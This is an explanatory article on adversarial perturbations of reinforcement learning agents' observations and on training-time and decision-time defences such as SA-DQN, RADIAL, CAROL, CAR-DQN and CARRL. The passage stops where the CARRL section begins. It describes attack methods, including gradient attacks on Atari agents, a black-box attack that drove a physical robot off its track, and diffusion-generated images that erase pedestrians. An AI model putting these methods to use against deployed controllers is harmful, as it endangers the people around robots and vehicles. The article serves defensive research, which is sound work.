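# Decision-time robustness for reinforcement learning agents: certified action selection and how it differs from training-time defences

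## Why small changes to an observation can mislead a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical score after each action and, over many attempts, adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Atari games and Go, to handle objects with robot arms and to drive. Most of these agents now choose their actions with a neural network, which can give very different outputs for two inputs that a person could hardly tell apart. An agent that does well when its sensors are accurate may therefore act badly when they are slightly wrong, whether the error comes from noise or from an attacker.

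### States, actions and Q-values

The basic terms can be illustrated with a robot that Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) trained in simulation to get past a pedestrian, in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The *state* is the true situation at one moment, which here consists of the pedestrian's position and speed, the sizes of the robot and the pedestrian, and the position of the robot's goal. An *action* is a move the robot can make. The robot travels at a constant 1 metre per second, and at each step it picks one of 11 changes of heading, spaced 6 degrees apart from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. The *reward* is the score for a step, which is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot observes into an action, for example "veer left when someone is close and go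 straight ahead otherwise".

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, one complete attempt at the task. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.97, a robot that reaches its goal after 30 steps gets a return of about 0.40, and a robot that hits the pedestrian after 5 steps gets about −0.21.

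The *Q-value* of an action is the return that the agent can expect from it:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in state s, take action a ]

Q(s, 12 degrees left) is the reward the robot will collect on average if it turns 12 degrees left now and follows its policy from then on. Nobody can list these values for every possible position of a pedestrian, so a *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates them. A DQN is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one estimate per action, 11 for this robot. During training, the algorithm compares the estimate Q(s, a) with a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which adds the reward received, r, to γ times the highest estimate at the next state s′. It then adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to shrink the squared difference.

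Once training ends, the agent follows the *greedy rule*: it takes the action with the highest Q-value at the observed state. If the highest of the 11 Q-values is for 12 degrees left, the robot turns 12 degrees left, whether that value leads the second-highest by 0.001 or by 0.5.

### A false reading and a real collision

An *observation perturbation* changes what the agent observes but not the true state of the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car with an error in its GPS coordinates, which plans a route from the wrong place and drives into a wall. In the paper's notation, the true state is s and the agent receives ν(s). It chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on s.

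A false reading causes loss only by leading the agent to choose a poor action, because the attacker changes neither the dynamics nor the rewards, as Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. Invented Q-values for two of the robot's headings illustrate this. When the robot observes the pedestrian's true position, going straight scores −0.10 and a sharp left turn scores 0.35, so the greedy rule turns left. If the attacker shifts the reported position 20 centimetres to the right, going straight scores 0.42 and the left turn scores 0.38, so the robot drives straight at the pedestrian, whose true position is unchanged.

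Both sets of numbers can be correct. If the pedestrian really were 20 centimetres further right, going straight might well be the best choice, so a better-trained Q-function doesn't solve the problem. Venkatesh and colleagues observe that even an accurate Q-function leaves the greedy rule open to attack, because the attacker can look for an observation whose best action is a bad one in the true state. The attacker knows the true state, and in the strongest attacks it also knows the agent's Q-values, while the agent has only the altered observation.

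A changed action is not always harmful, though. On a small navigation task, Venkatesh and colleagues ran a standard attack that tries to make the network's preferred action look unattractive. It flipped the greedy action in 28% of the states that an ordinary DQN visited, but the average return barely moved, from 4.08 to 4.06. They then used the same budget for an attack that searched at every step for the observation that would trigger the action with the lowest value in the true state. The average return fell to −20.75. Most wrong actions do little harm, but a few at the wrong moment can greatly reduce the return. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that perturbations compound along a trajectory, unlike in supervised learning, where a network labels separate examples. A wrong turn changes the robot's position, and the next false reading affects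 what it does from there.

### How much change counts as small

If an attacker could report any state, the agent could learn nothing from its observations, so every analysis assumes a limit on how much an attacker or noise can change an observation. This limit is the *perturbation budget*, written ε. The *ε-ball* is the set of all states within that budget of a given observation. If the sensors report the pedestrian at some point and the budget is 10 centimetres, his true position is within 10 centimetres of that point. The agent can work out this set without seeing the true state, and most worst-case defences start from it.

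The shape of the ball depends on how one measures distance. The usual measures are the ℓp norms:

‖x‖p = (|x₁|ᵖ + … + |xₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), for p of 1 or more

Suppose the reported position is off by 10 centimetres east and 10 centimetres north. The ℓ1 norm adds the two errors and gives 20 centimetres. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, about 14 centimetres. The ℓ∞ norm, the limit of the ℓp norm as p grows, keeps only the largest error and gives 10 centimetres. A budget of 10 centimetres therefore allows this reading under ℓ∞, whose ball is a square, but not under ℓ2, whose ball is a disc, or ℓ1, whose ball is a diamond.

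For images, one number can serve as the budget for every input, because every pixel uses the same brightness scale. A robot's inputs have no common scale. A single ε of 0.1 would mean 10 centimetres of error in the pedestrian's position, 0.1 metres per second in his speed and 10 centimetres in the robot's own radius, which the robot's makers know exactly. Set ε large enough for the worst sensor and the agent will guard against errors that cannot happen; set it to suit the best sensor and real errors will fall outside the ball. Everett and colleagues therefore make ε a vector with one entry per input channel. They divide each channel's error by its own budget before taking the norm, and the ball contains every state for which the result is at most 1:

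‖(s − s₀) ⊘ ε‖p ≤ 1, where ⊘ means division channel by channel and s₀ is the centre of the ball

Under ℓ∞, no channel may be off by more than its own ε. A channel with a budget of zero cannot change at all (the formal definition uses a limit to avoid dividing by zero). In the pedestrian task, Everett and colleagues gave a non-zero budget only to the two coordinates of the other agent's position.

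Some attacks on observations do not fit in any such ball. An attacker might alter what an image shows by making large changes to many pixels while keeping the image natural-looking. Venkatesh and colleagues exclude such attacks, including those that use diffusion models (a type of image generator), from their threat model, so a guarantee stated for an ε-ball does not cover them.

### Attacks on game-playing networks, and on a real robot

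The first demonstrations came from Atari games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders using three different algorithms, including DQN, then altered the images the trained networks received. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001) cut the agent's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so converting the picture to 8 bits would erase the change. An attacker limited to changes this small would need access to the numbers inside the program and could not succeed by holding something in front of a camera.

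Such a tiny change can matter because its effects add up over many pixels. Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which works out whether making each pixel brighter or darker would push the network away from the action it ranks highest, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. The input was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the network were linear, with weights of equal size, the effects of these changes would add up, while those of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. The crafted change would then move the output about 168 times as far as a typical random one (168 is the square root of 28,224). Deep networks aren't linear, but Huang and colleagues remark that they are often linear over surprisingly large regions.

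The same experiments also tested attacks under the ℓ1 norm, which lets an attacker change a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, the most effective ℓ1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. For a given ε, ℓ1 attacks did more damage than attacks under the other two norms. Attacks that Huang and colleagues computed on one network also worked on others trained for the same game, though less well, so keeping the weights secret offered only partial protection. Kos and Song's *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reports that small steps away from a real image in the attack's direction could drastically change the agent's chosen action.

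The argument from pixel counts is much weaker for a robot that reads only a few numbers. The danger for such a robot is more ordinary, because an error of 20 centimetres can be the difference between a near miss and a collision.

Attacks have since succeeded on physical robots. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) altered the processed sensor data of a small wheeled robot driving round an indoor track, without access to its neural network. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. Random noise with the same perturbation budget never drove it off in 5 runs, so a test with random noise alone would have missed the weakness. An attack can also make an agent break its designers' rules with little loss of reward. In a driving simulator, the same method raised the average number of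 speeding steps per episode from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

How vulnerable an agent is depends heavily on the task. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, measured the share of normal return that agents kept, averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05. On a lunar-landing task, a DQN kept 79% under the fast gradient sign method, and an agent trained with another algorithm kept 59% under a stronger, repeated version of that attack. On a highway-driving task, undefended agents lost at most 3%.

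### Other ways to make an agent fail

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists observations as one of five targets for attack, alongside the environment, rewards, actions and policies. A defence against false observations may be useless against attacks on the other four.

When the *dynamics change*, the agent sees the true state, but the world responds unexpectedly to its actions. For example, a robot's wheels slip on a wet floor, or someone pushes it. Zhang and colleagues note that in the standard theory for this case, the robust Markov decision process, an opponent chooses how the state changes, but the agent still observes the state accurately. This theory suits errors in mass or friction better than sensor errors.

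Another agent can also mislead a trained agent by behaving strangely. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. They trained a blocker that never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and still won 86% of episodes, against 47% for a normal blocker. When they hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Everett and colleagues therefore describe this opponent as, in essence, an attacker on observations. However, the runner's observations were accurate, so an agent that allows for a few centimetres of sensor error would have no reason to doubt them.

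An attacker with access to training can poison what the agent learns. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which altered rewards led Q-learning to adopt the attacker's preferred policy. If someone had rewarded the robot for brushing past pedestrians, its Q-values would be wrong even at the true state, and using those values more carefully would not correct them. In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) call attacks on learning training-time attacks and those on a finished agent test-time attacks. Observation perturbations, as defined here, are test-time attacks, though defences against them can be applied during training.

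### Changing the weights or changing the decision

A *training-time defence* makes an agent robust by changing how its network's weights are trained. The best-known example is adversarial training, in which the agent learns from perturbed observations or against an attacker. Once deployed, the agent can still apply the greedy rule and needs one pass through the network per decision. The protection may be incomplete. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Korkmaz found in 2023 that even state-of-the-art robust agents remained vulnerable to perturbations along certain directions that do not depend on the policy.

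A *decision-time defence* changes what the agent computes between receiving an observation and acting. It can leave the weights unchanged, which helps when retraining is expensive or when the network came from someone else, but it adds computation at every step. For example, Everett and colleagues' CARRL algorithm runs on top of a trained DQN and selects the action whose worst Q-value over the ε-ball is highest.

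A simple test to distinguish training-time from decision-time defences is to keep the agent's weights, remove the extra computation and return to the greedy rule. Any robustness that remains comes from training, though three cases need more care.

Some developers combine both kinds of defence by training a network on noisy observations and then smoothing it, which means averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of each observation. Fan and colleagues test noise training alone, as a way to harden the weights, while Mohan and colleagues count smoothing with Gaussian noise among the defences that need no retraining. The guarantee comes from the averaging at decision time, which limits how fast the output can change, whatever the weights are. Much of the performance may come from training on noise, which helps the network produce sensible outputs for the noisy copies.

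A verifier is a program that checks whether any perturbation within the budget could change the network's decision. It can run while the agent is operating, but by itself it is neither a training-time nor a decision-time defence, because it doesn't change the agent's action. Everett and colleagues criticise the methods that reinforcement learning inherited from image classification for attaching a warning to a decision without specifying what to do next. A classifier can perhaps pass a doubtful image to a person, but a robot two metres from a pedestrian has to do something, and carrying straight on is also an action. A verifier combined with a rule such as "brake when the verifier raises a warning" is a decision-time defence.

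The hardest case to classify is belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, a method by Sun and Zheng. It keeps track of the true states that are consistent with what the agent has seen and done, and it assumes the worst of them both in the target that trains the Q-values and when the agent picks an action. This makes it both a training-time and a decision-time defence, so a good score for the whole method is not enough to tell which part is responsible. Venkatesh and colleagues separate the two by keeping each set of learned Q-values fixed and running it under both the greedy rule and the worst-case rule. If the protection disappears under the greedy rule, pessimistic training did not build it into the Q-values.

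## How training-time defences work and what they guarantee

### Training on attacked observations

The most direct way to harden an agent is to attack it while it learns. At some training steps an attack algorithm computes a perturbation δ within the budget, and the agent receives s + δ instead of s. In its simplest form, a DQN trained this way shrinks the error

L = ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s + δ, a) )²

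and so learns to give the altered observation the value that belongs to the true state. Behzadan and Munir tried a version of this in 2017. According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), they periodically added perturbed states to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which a DQN learns. They chose perturbations that made the gap between the network's estimate and its target as large as possible.

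Researchers borrowed this idea from image classification, where it is easier to apply. A perturbed photograph of a cat still has the label "cat", and the set of photographs doesn't depend on the classifier's performance. A reinforcement learning agent, however, gathers its own data, so if attacks make it crash in the first second of every episode, it never experiences the rest of the task. Strong attacks can therefore leave the agent with nothing to learn from, while weak ones produce little robustness. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* traces this problem through the literature.

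Early results from training agents under attack were poor. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, Behzadan and Munir raised the score under attack from −21 to −5. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues retested the method with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small gradient steps and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one. Agents trained with attacks on half their frames again scored −21. In the Atari game BankHeist, they scored 1,126 without an attacker and 9 with one.

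Training under attack worked less well for simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues trained Hopper, a one-legged robot, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm whose network outputs action probabilities instead of Q-values. Without an attacker, an ordinary agent earned 3,168 and one that had trained under attack half the time earned 174. The training attack may be partly responsible, because it searched for the observation with the lowest estimated state value. Zhang and colleagues call this the wrong target, since a state that looks bad may still lead the agent to a good action.

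Recent defences still train on attacked observations, but combine this with other methods. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) perturbs a fraction of each training batch and penalises changes in the agent's action probabilities. Together, these reduced the number of actions that attacks changed. The training perturbations target a frozen, pre-trained network, which keeps the attack stable while the agent learns, but a real attacker would target the finished network. Training on attacked observations may do little by itself. Venkatesh and colleagues found that Q-learning with such data and an ordinary greedy target did about as well under attack as standard Q-learning.

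### The attacker's problem and the agent's problem

Zhang and colleagues argued that methods borrowed from classification failed because they lacked a theory, and proposed the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. The SA-MDP adds a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may report in each state s, usually the ε-ball around s. The attacker chooses its report by a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

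For a fixed agent, the attacker's problem is itself an ordinary MDP. The attacker's "actions" are the observations it can report, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If the agent takes action a with probability π(a | ŝ) when it observes ŝ, its worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here p gives the transition probabilities and R the reward, both at the true state s. When there are few enough states to list, applying this equation repeatedly converges to the exact worst-case value. A best deterministic attack therefore exists, and no randomized attack can do better. An attacker can search for it with the same algorithms used to train agents.

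The agent's problem is harder. Every ordinary finite MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. Zhang and colleagues used a three-state example to prove that an SA-MDP may have no best memoryless policy, though two states are enough to show why.

Suppose a robot is either in a corridor or at its charging dock. In the corridor, moving earns 1 and takes it to the dock, while staying earns 0. At the dock, staying earns 1, while moving earns 0 and takes it back to the corridor. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. Without an attacker, the robot moves in the corridor, stays at the dock and earns 100 from either start. Now suppose an attacker can report either place to the robot at any time.

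| Memoryless policy | Worst-case return from the corridor | Worst-case return from the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the reading | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 |
| Always move | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 |

A robot that trusts its readings earns nothing, because the attacker always reports the other place. To earn 100 from the dock, the robot must stay whatever it observes. That policy earns nothing from the corridor, where tossing a coin would earn 50, so no single memoryless policy is best from both starts. Memory would help if the robot could also see its rewards. It could stay once, conclude from a reward of 0 that it was in the corridor, and move. Its worst-case returns would be 100 from the dock and 99 from the corridor.

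Researchers disagree about how often real tasks resemble this example. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that they rarely do. If no perturbation within the budget leads to a state with a different best action, the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack, and robustness does not reduce clean return. The exceptions are states within ε of a tie between best actions or of a sudden jump in the true Q-values. Li and colleagues argue that such states take up almost no volume in complex tasks.

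Even a small volume of exceptions may matter, as the pedestrian task shows. As the pedestrian's position varies, the robot's best action must switch at some point from passing on the left to passing on the right, and every position within the budget of that switch is an exception. Where values change gently, the two actions have almost the same value near the switch, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. But close to a collision, a shift of a few centimetres can make a good action disastrous, and an attacker can wait for such moments.

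### SA-DQN: penalising a change of action

Zhang and colleagues' own defence trains the agent to act the same way throughout the ε-ball. They proved that an attacker can lower a policy's value by at most

α · max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

The maximum is over all states s and all reports ŝ in B(s). D is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two sets of action probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward, although no return can exceed 100 times the largest reward. A DQN always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so D is either 0 or 1. The theorem is therefore useful for a DQN only if no perturbation ever changes the agent's action, in which case it guarantees that the agent loses nothing.

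The bound nonetheless suggests what to penalise. For a DQN, Zhang and colleagues add this term, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary training loss:

Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) of [ max over a ≠ a\* of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ], −c }

The action a\* is the greedy choice at the true state, and c is a small positive margin. In the pedestrian example, the greedy action at the true position is the left turn. At the position the attacker reports, the left turn trails going straight by 0.04, so the true state contributes a penalty of at least 0.04. Training changes the weights until the left turn leads by at least c everywhere in the ball, after which the penalty no longer changes them.

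This protection can distort the network's values. The penalty pushes the network towards turning left even at the reported position, where going straight may be the best action. It also protects whichever action the network currently rates highest, even if that action is bad.

To compute the penalty, the training algorithm must find the worst ŝ in the ball. PGD searches for it but may miss it. A convex relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear units with linear bounds, which gives an upper limit on the penalty. The choice made a large difference in the 2020 experiments, which used an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, one grey level of an 8-bit image. In RoadRunner, agents trained with PGD scored 34,032 without an attack and 20,402 under a PGD attack. Agents trained with the convex relaxation scored about 44,700 in both cases. In Freeway, the convex version scored 30 with or without an attack, though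 an ordinary DQN scored 34 without one.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often they could prove that no perturbation within the budget would change the agent's action. With the convex version, they could prove this for 100% of actions in Pong and Freeway, 98% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. With the PGD version, they could not prove it for any actions in the four games, even in Pong, where the agent kept a perfect score under attack.

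The PPO version improved robustness on simulated robots, but attacks still reduced returns substantially. Under the strongest of five attacks, the return of an ordinary Hopper agent fell from 3,168 to 734, while the returns of two agents trained with the new penalty fell from above 3,500 to between 1,200 and 1,400. A weaker attack, which used the value estimates from training, reduced the ordinary agent's return only to 1,799, so testing with that attack alone would have made the agent look more robust than it was. The penalty could also improve performance without an attack. On Humanoid, a robot whose state has 376 numbers, it raised the return from 5,271 to more than 6,400.

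### RADIAL: penalising overlapping bounds

SA-DQN's penalty treats every change of action as equally bad. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, weight each possible change by how much the agent would lose. Their method, RADIAL, minimises

L = κL_nom + (1 − κ)L_adv

where L_nom is the ordinary loss and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between clean and robust performance. For a DQN, the second part compares the action taken, a, with every alternative y:

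L_adv = E[ Σ_y D(y) · max(0, U(y) − L(a) + D(y)/2) ], where D(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y))

Over the ε-ball, U(y) is an upper bound on the Q-value of the alternative action y, and L(a) is a lower bound on the Q-value of the action taken, a. If L(a) is above U(y), no perturbation within the ball can make the agent prefer y. The extra D(y)/2 requires a margin between the two bounds.

If the robot turns left, say the Q-value is 0.35 and its lower bound is 0.30. Going straight has a Q-value of −0.10 but an upper bound of 0.42. D is 0.45, so the penalty is 0.45 × (0.42 − 0.30 + 0.225), or about 0.155. A gentler left turn might have a Q-value of 0.34 and an upper bound of 0.45. Its bounds overlap more, but D is only 0.01, so the penalty is about 0.0016. RADIAL therefore penalises confusion between two almost equally good turns much less than confusion between turning left and going straight,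 which would hit the pedestrian.

The bounds come from interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single input. If x lies in 1 ± 0.1 and y in 0.5 ± 0.1, the output of a unit that computes 2x − 3y has a centre of 0.5 and a half-width of 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it lies between 0 and 1. The next layer starts from that range. The method is fast enough for training, but the ranges grow loose in deep networks because it ignores how the units depend on each other.

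In the 2021 experiments at a budget of 1/255, RADIAL matched or beat SA-DQN in all four Atari games under PGD. It scored 1,350 against 1,237 in BankHeist and 33 against 30 in Freeway, tied in Pong and nearly tied in RoadRunner. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested agents for 1,000 episodes on unseen game levels. In Fruitbot, attacks with a budget of 5/255 reduced an ordinary agent's score from 26.1 to 8.5 and a RADIAL agent's from 26.1 to 25.8. In Jumper, RADIAL training lowered the clean score on training levels to 6.6, compared with 8.7 for an ordinary agent.

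PGD may exaggerate how safe an agent is, because it is designed to change the agent's action, whether or not the new one is worse. Some agents in these experiments scored higher under attack than without it. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore devised a harsher test, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, it uses the output bounds to find the actions that an attacker might be able to trigger, then makes the agent take the one with the lowest value. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under PGD and 0 on this test, while RADIAL scored 45,770. The test isn't exact, because loose bounds can let in actions that no attacker could trigger, and the action with the lowest value at a given step isn't always the most damaging in the long run.

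Robust training does not itself produce a certificate. Oikarinen and colleagues decline to call these methods "certified defence", because training on some states proves nothing about states the agent has not seen. A certificate requires running a verifier at each new state, and robust training only makes that check more likely to succeed.

### Training against a learned attacker

SA-DQN and RADIAL look one decision ahead. An attacker that plans could accept a harmless-looking change now because it leads the robot into a narrow gap where the next change causes a collision. ATLA, or alternating training with learned adversaries, prepares the agent for such opponents. It follows from the result that the attacker's problem is an MDP, so a second network can learn to attack by reinforcement learning. The two networks pursue opposite goals:

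max over π, min over ν, of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with ν(s) in B(s)

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent's weights stay fixed while the attacker learns which false observations most reduce the agent's return over a whole episode. In the second, the attacker's weights stay fixed while the agent learns to maximise its return when given those observations.

Venkatesh and colleagues describe ATLA's result as robust in practice but resource-intensive and sometimes unstable to train. Each phase changes the problem the other network has just learned to solve, so progress in one can undo progress in the other. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* adds that alternating training and its game-theoretic successors do not scale to image inputs. ATLA also gives no proof of robustness, because a stronger attacker may exist than any found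 in training.

WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, directly estimates the worst-case value of the agent's actions instead of training a separate attacker. It combines this estimate with the ordinary training target and, like SA-DQN, encourages the policy to change little under perturbation. Li and colleagues credit WocaR-RL with making robust training more efficient.

### CAROL: a bound on return

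The defences described so far protect single actions or train against particular attackers. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) set out to bound the total reward over many steps under every allowed attack in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*. Because this requires knowing where each action leads, their method, CAROL, learns a model of the environment alongside the policy.

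CAROL tracks a box that contains every state the agent could have reached, with a range for each number in the state. At each step it widens the box by the perturbation budget to cover every possible false observation, then passes the widened box through the policy to get a range of actions. It passes the states and actions through the learned model, with an allowance for the model's error, to get the next box and a range of rewards. The sum of the lowest rewards is a lower bound on the total reward for that run.

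In a small example from Yang and colleagues, the state starts at 1, the policy's action equals the observed state, and the reward is the state plus the action. The next state is that sum plus noise with a mean of 0. An attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5, so the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the first reward between 1.5 and 2.5. Without the noise, the second state also lies between 1.5 and 2.5, the second observation and action between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The expected return over two steps is between 4 and 8, compared with 6 without an attacker.

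During training, CAROL penalises the gap between the clean return and this lower bound whenever it exceeds a chosen limit. After training, it averages the lower bound over N runs. If R̂ is this average, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true return R under the best attack satisfies

R ≥ R̂ − √( Var / (δN) ) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) C

Var is the variance of the lower bound between runs, T is the number of steps, and δ_E is the probability that the model's error exceeds the allowed amount at a given step. C is a remainder term that Yang and colleagues describe as depending on T in a later version of the paper. The first correction shrinks with more runs, and the second, which otherwise grows quickly with the number of steps, shrinks with a better model. The experiments used a δ_E of 0.1, so the factor in front of C is 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.88 after 20. The proof also assumes that noise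 in the environment does not depend on the state.

CAROL's certified results were modest. It trained with budgets of 0.05 to 0.075 on four simulated robots, but Yang and colleagues computed the certificates at a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. Even at that smaller budget, CAROL couldn't give a good bound for the four-legged Ant over 10 steps or for HalfCheetah over 20, though an episode normally lasts up to 1,000. Its certified bounds were still better than those for the PPO versions of SA-DQN and RADIAL, whose training did not aim at a bound on return.

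Under actual attacks, CAROL did about as well as those two methods. In Ant it scored 5,362, against 5,327 for the PPO version of SA-DQN and 406 for an undefended agent that also learned a model. In Walker2d it scored 3,774, against 4,444 for the PPO version of SA-DQN.

### CAR-DQN: reducing the largest error

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) introduced CAR-DQN, which starts from a different explanation of why ordinary agents are vulnerable. Li and colleagues extended the theory and added a PPO version in 2025. Ordinary DQN training reduces the average gap between the network's estimates and their targets, so a network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in small regions of the state space. If those regions are spread evenly, almost every state has one within ε of it. The agent rarely meets them by chance, so it performs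 well, but an attacker who searches the ε-ball around a state will find them.

Li and colleagues proved that this can happen. They constructed a task in which a Q-function with an arbitrarily small average error chooses well at almost every state, yet has a harmful perturbation within reach of every state. If the *largest* error is small instead, the vulnerable states in that task shrink to a region of about 2ε around the point where the best action changes. CAR-DQN therefore minimises a computable substitute for

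max over s and a of | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

where r and s′ stand for averages over what can happen next.

In 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues trained CAR-DQN agents on four Atari games with five random seeds each. Throughout training, the agents scored nearly the same with and without a ten-step PGD attack. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that robustness need not reduce clean return, at least against PGD at the budgets they used. The result may not extend to stronger attacks. They cite a 2024 attack that coordinates its perturbations across steps and further degrades the performance of robust agents.

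### Attacks that change what an image shows

All these defences assume that the false observation stays inside the ε-ball, which for images excludes the attacks that matter most to a driver. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sun, Liu, Ding and Zheng, illustrates this with a simulated car approaching a crossing. PGD with a budget of 15/255 covers the image in visible noise but leaves the pedestrians in place. The paper's proposed attack, SHIFT, removes the pedestrians and produces a clean image of an empty crossing.

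SHIFT uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. The attacker first trains the model on ordinary episodes to predict the next image from recent images and actions. During an attack, the attacker uses the agent's Q-values to steer each denoising step towards an image that will lead the agent to choose an action with a low value in the true state. A second network, trained to recognise realistic images, keeps the result plausible. The attacker needs the true state, the agent's policy and a separate diffusion model for each environment, but can attack a new agent in the same environment without retraining the diffusion model.

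SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O bases each false image on the true history, so most of the scene is accurate and only a detail, such as a pedestrian, disappears. An object that vanishes between two frames is suspicious, however. SHIFT-I continues the false history that the agent has already seen, and may show that a car has crossed safely when it is still approaching. This false history drifts so far from reality that a single accurate reading would expose it.

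Training inside the ε-ball protected agents unevenly. The table below shows average scores when SHIFT-O attacked every step. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN scored 34.1 in Freeway, 21.0 in Pong and 40.3 in the driving simulator.

| Training | Freeway | Pong | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.2 | −21.0 | 9.8 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | −21.0 | 5.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | −21.0 | 5.2 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | −20.8 | 0.9 |

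In Freeway, robust training preserved a good part of the score. In Pong it did not help, and attacking only a quarter of the steps reduced every agent in the table to −20 or lower. In the driving simulator, all three robustly trained agents did worse than the ordinary one, but the order may not be reliable because each entry is based on ten runs and results varied widely between them.

A better loss function could not fully fix this. If the false image is exactly what the camera would record at an empty crossing, an agent that sees only that image must either drive on or brake at every empty crossing, the same choice the corridor robot faced.

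### What training fixes in advance

The designer of a training-time defence has to choose the budget before training starts, and an agent can lose its protection when the real error exceeds that budget. Oikarinen and colleagues trained SA-DQN and RADIAL at 1/255 and then raised the attacker's budget. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN's score fell from 44,300 to 20,170 at 3/255 and 3,350 at 5/255, while RADIAL's fell from 44,445 to 39,560 and 23,820 at the same budgets. Training with too large a budget can also lower an agent's score under weaker attacks. On HalfCheetah, they trained RADIAL for a budget of 0.15, and under attack at that budget it scored 4,009, compared with 1,484 for an ordinary agent. At half that budget, the ordinary agent scored 5,179 and RADIAL scored 4,480.

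The designer also chooses the kind of perturbation before training. A network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes to pixels has no guarantee against a rotated image or a missing pedestrian. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that RADIAL could use bounds for rotations or brightness changes, but the designer would have to choose those before training too.

Changing any of these choices means training again. On Oikarinen and colleagues' hardware, a full training run took 17 hours with RADIAL and 35 hours with SA-DQN. If a robot's owner replaces its camera with a noisier one, the existing weights were trained for the old budget, and retraining requires access to the environment or a good simulator.

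## Choosing the action with the best worst case: the CARRL algorithm

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced CARRL, short for Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL, and Everett and colleagues added proofs and variants the following year. Unlike a training-time defence, CARRL needs the perturbation budget, ε, only when it chooses an action. If a robot gets a new, noisier camera, its owner can raise ε and keep the same network.

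### From checking a decision to choosing one

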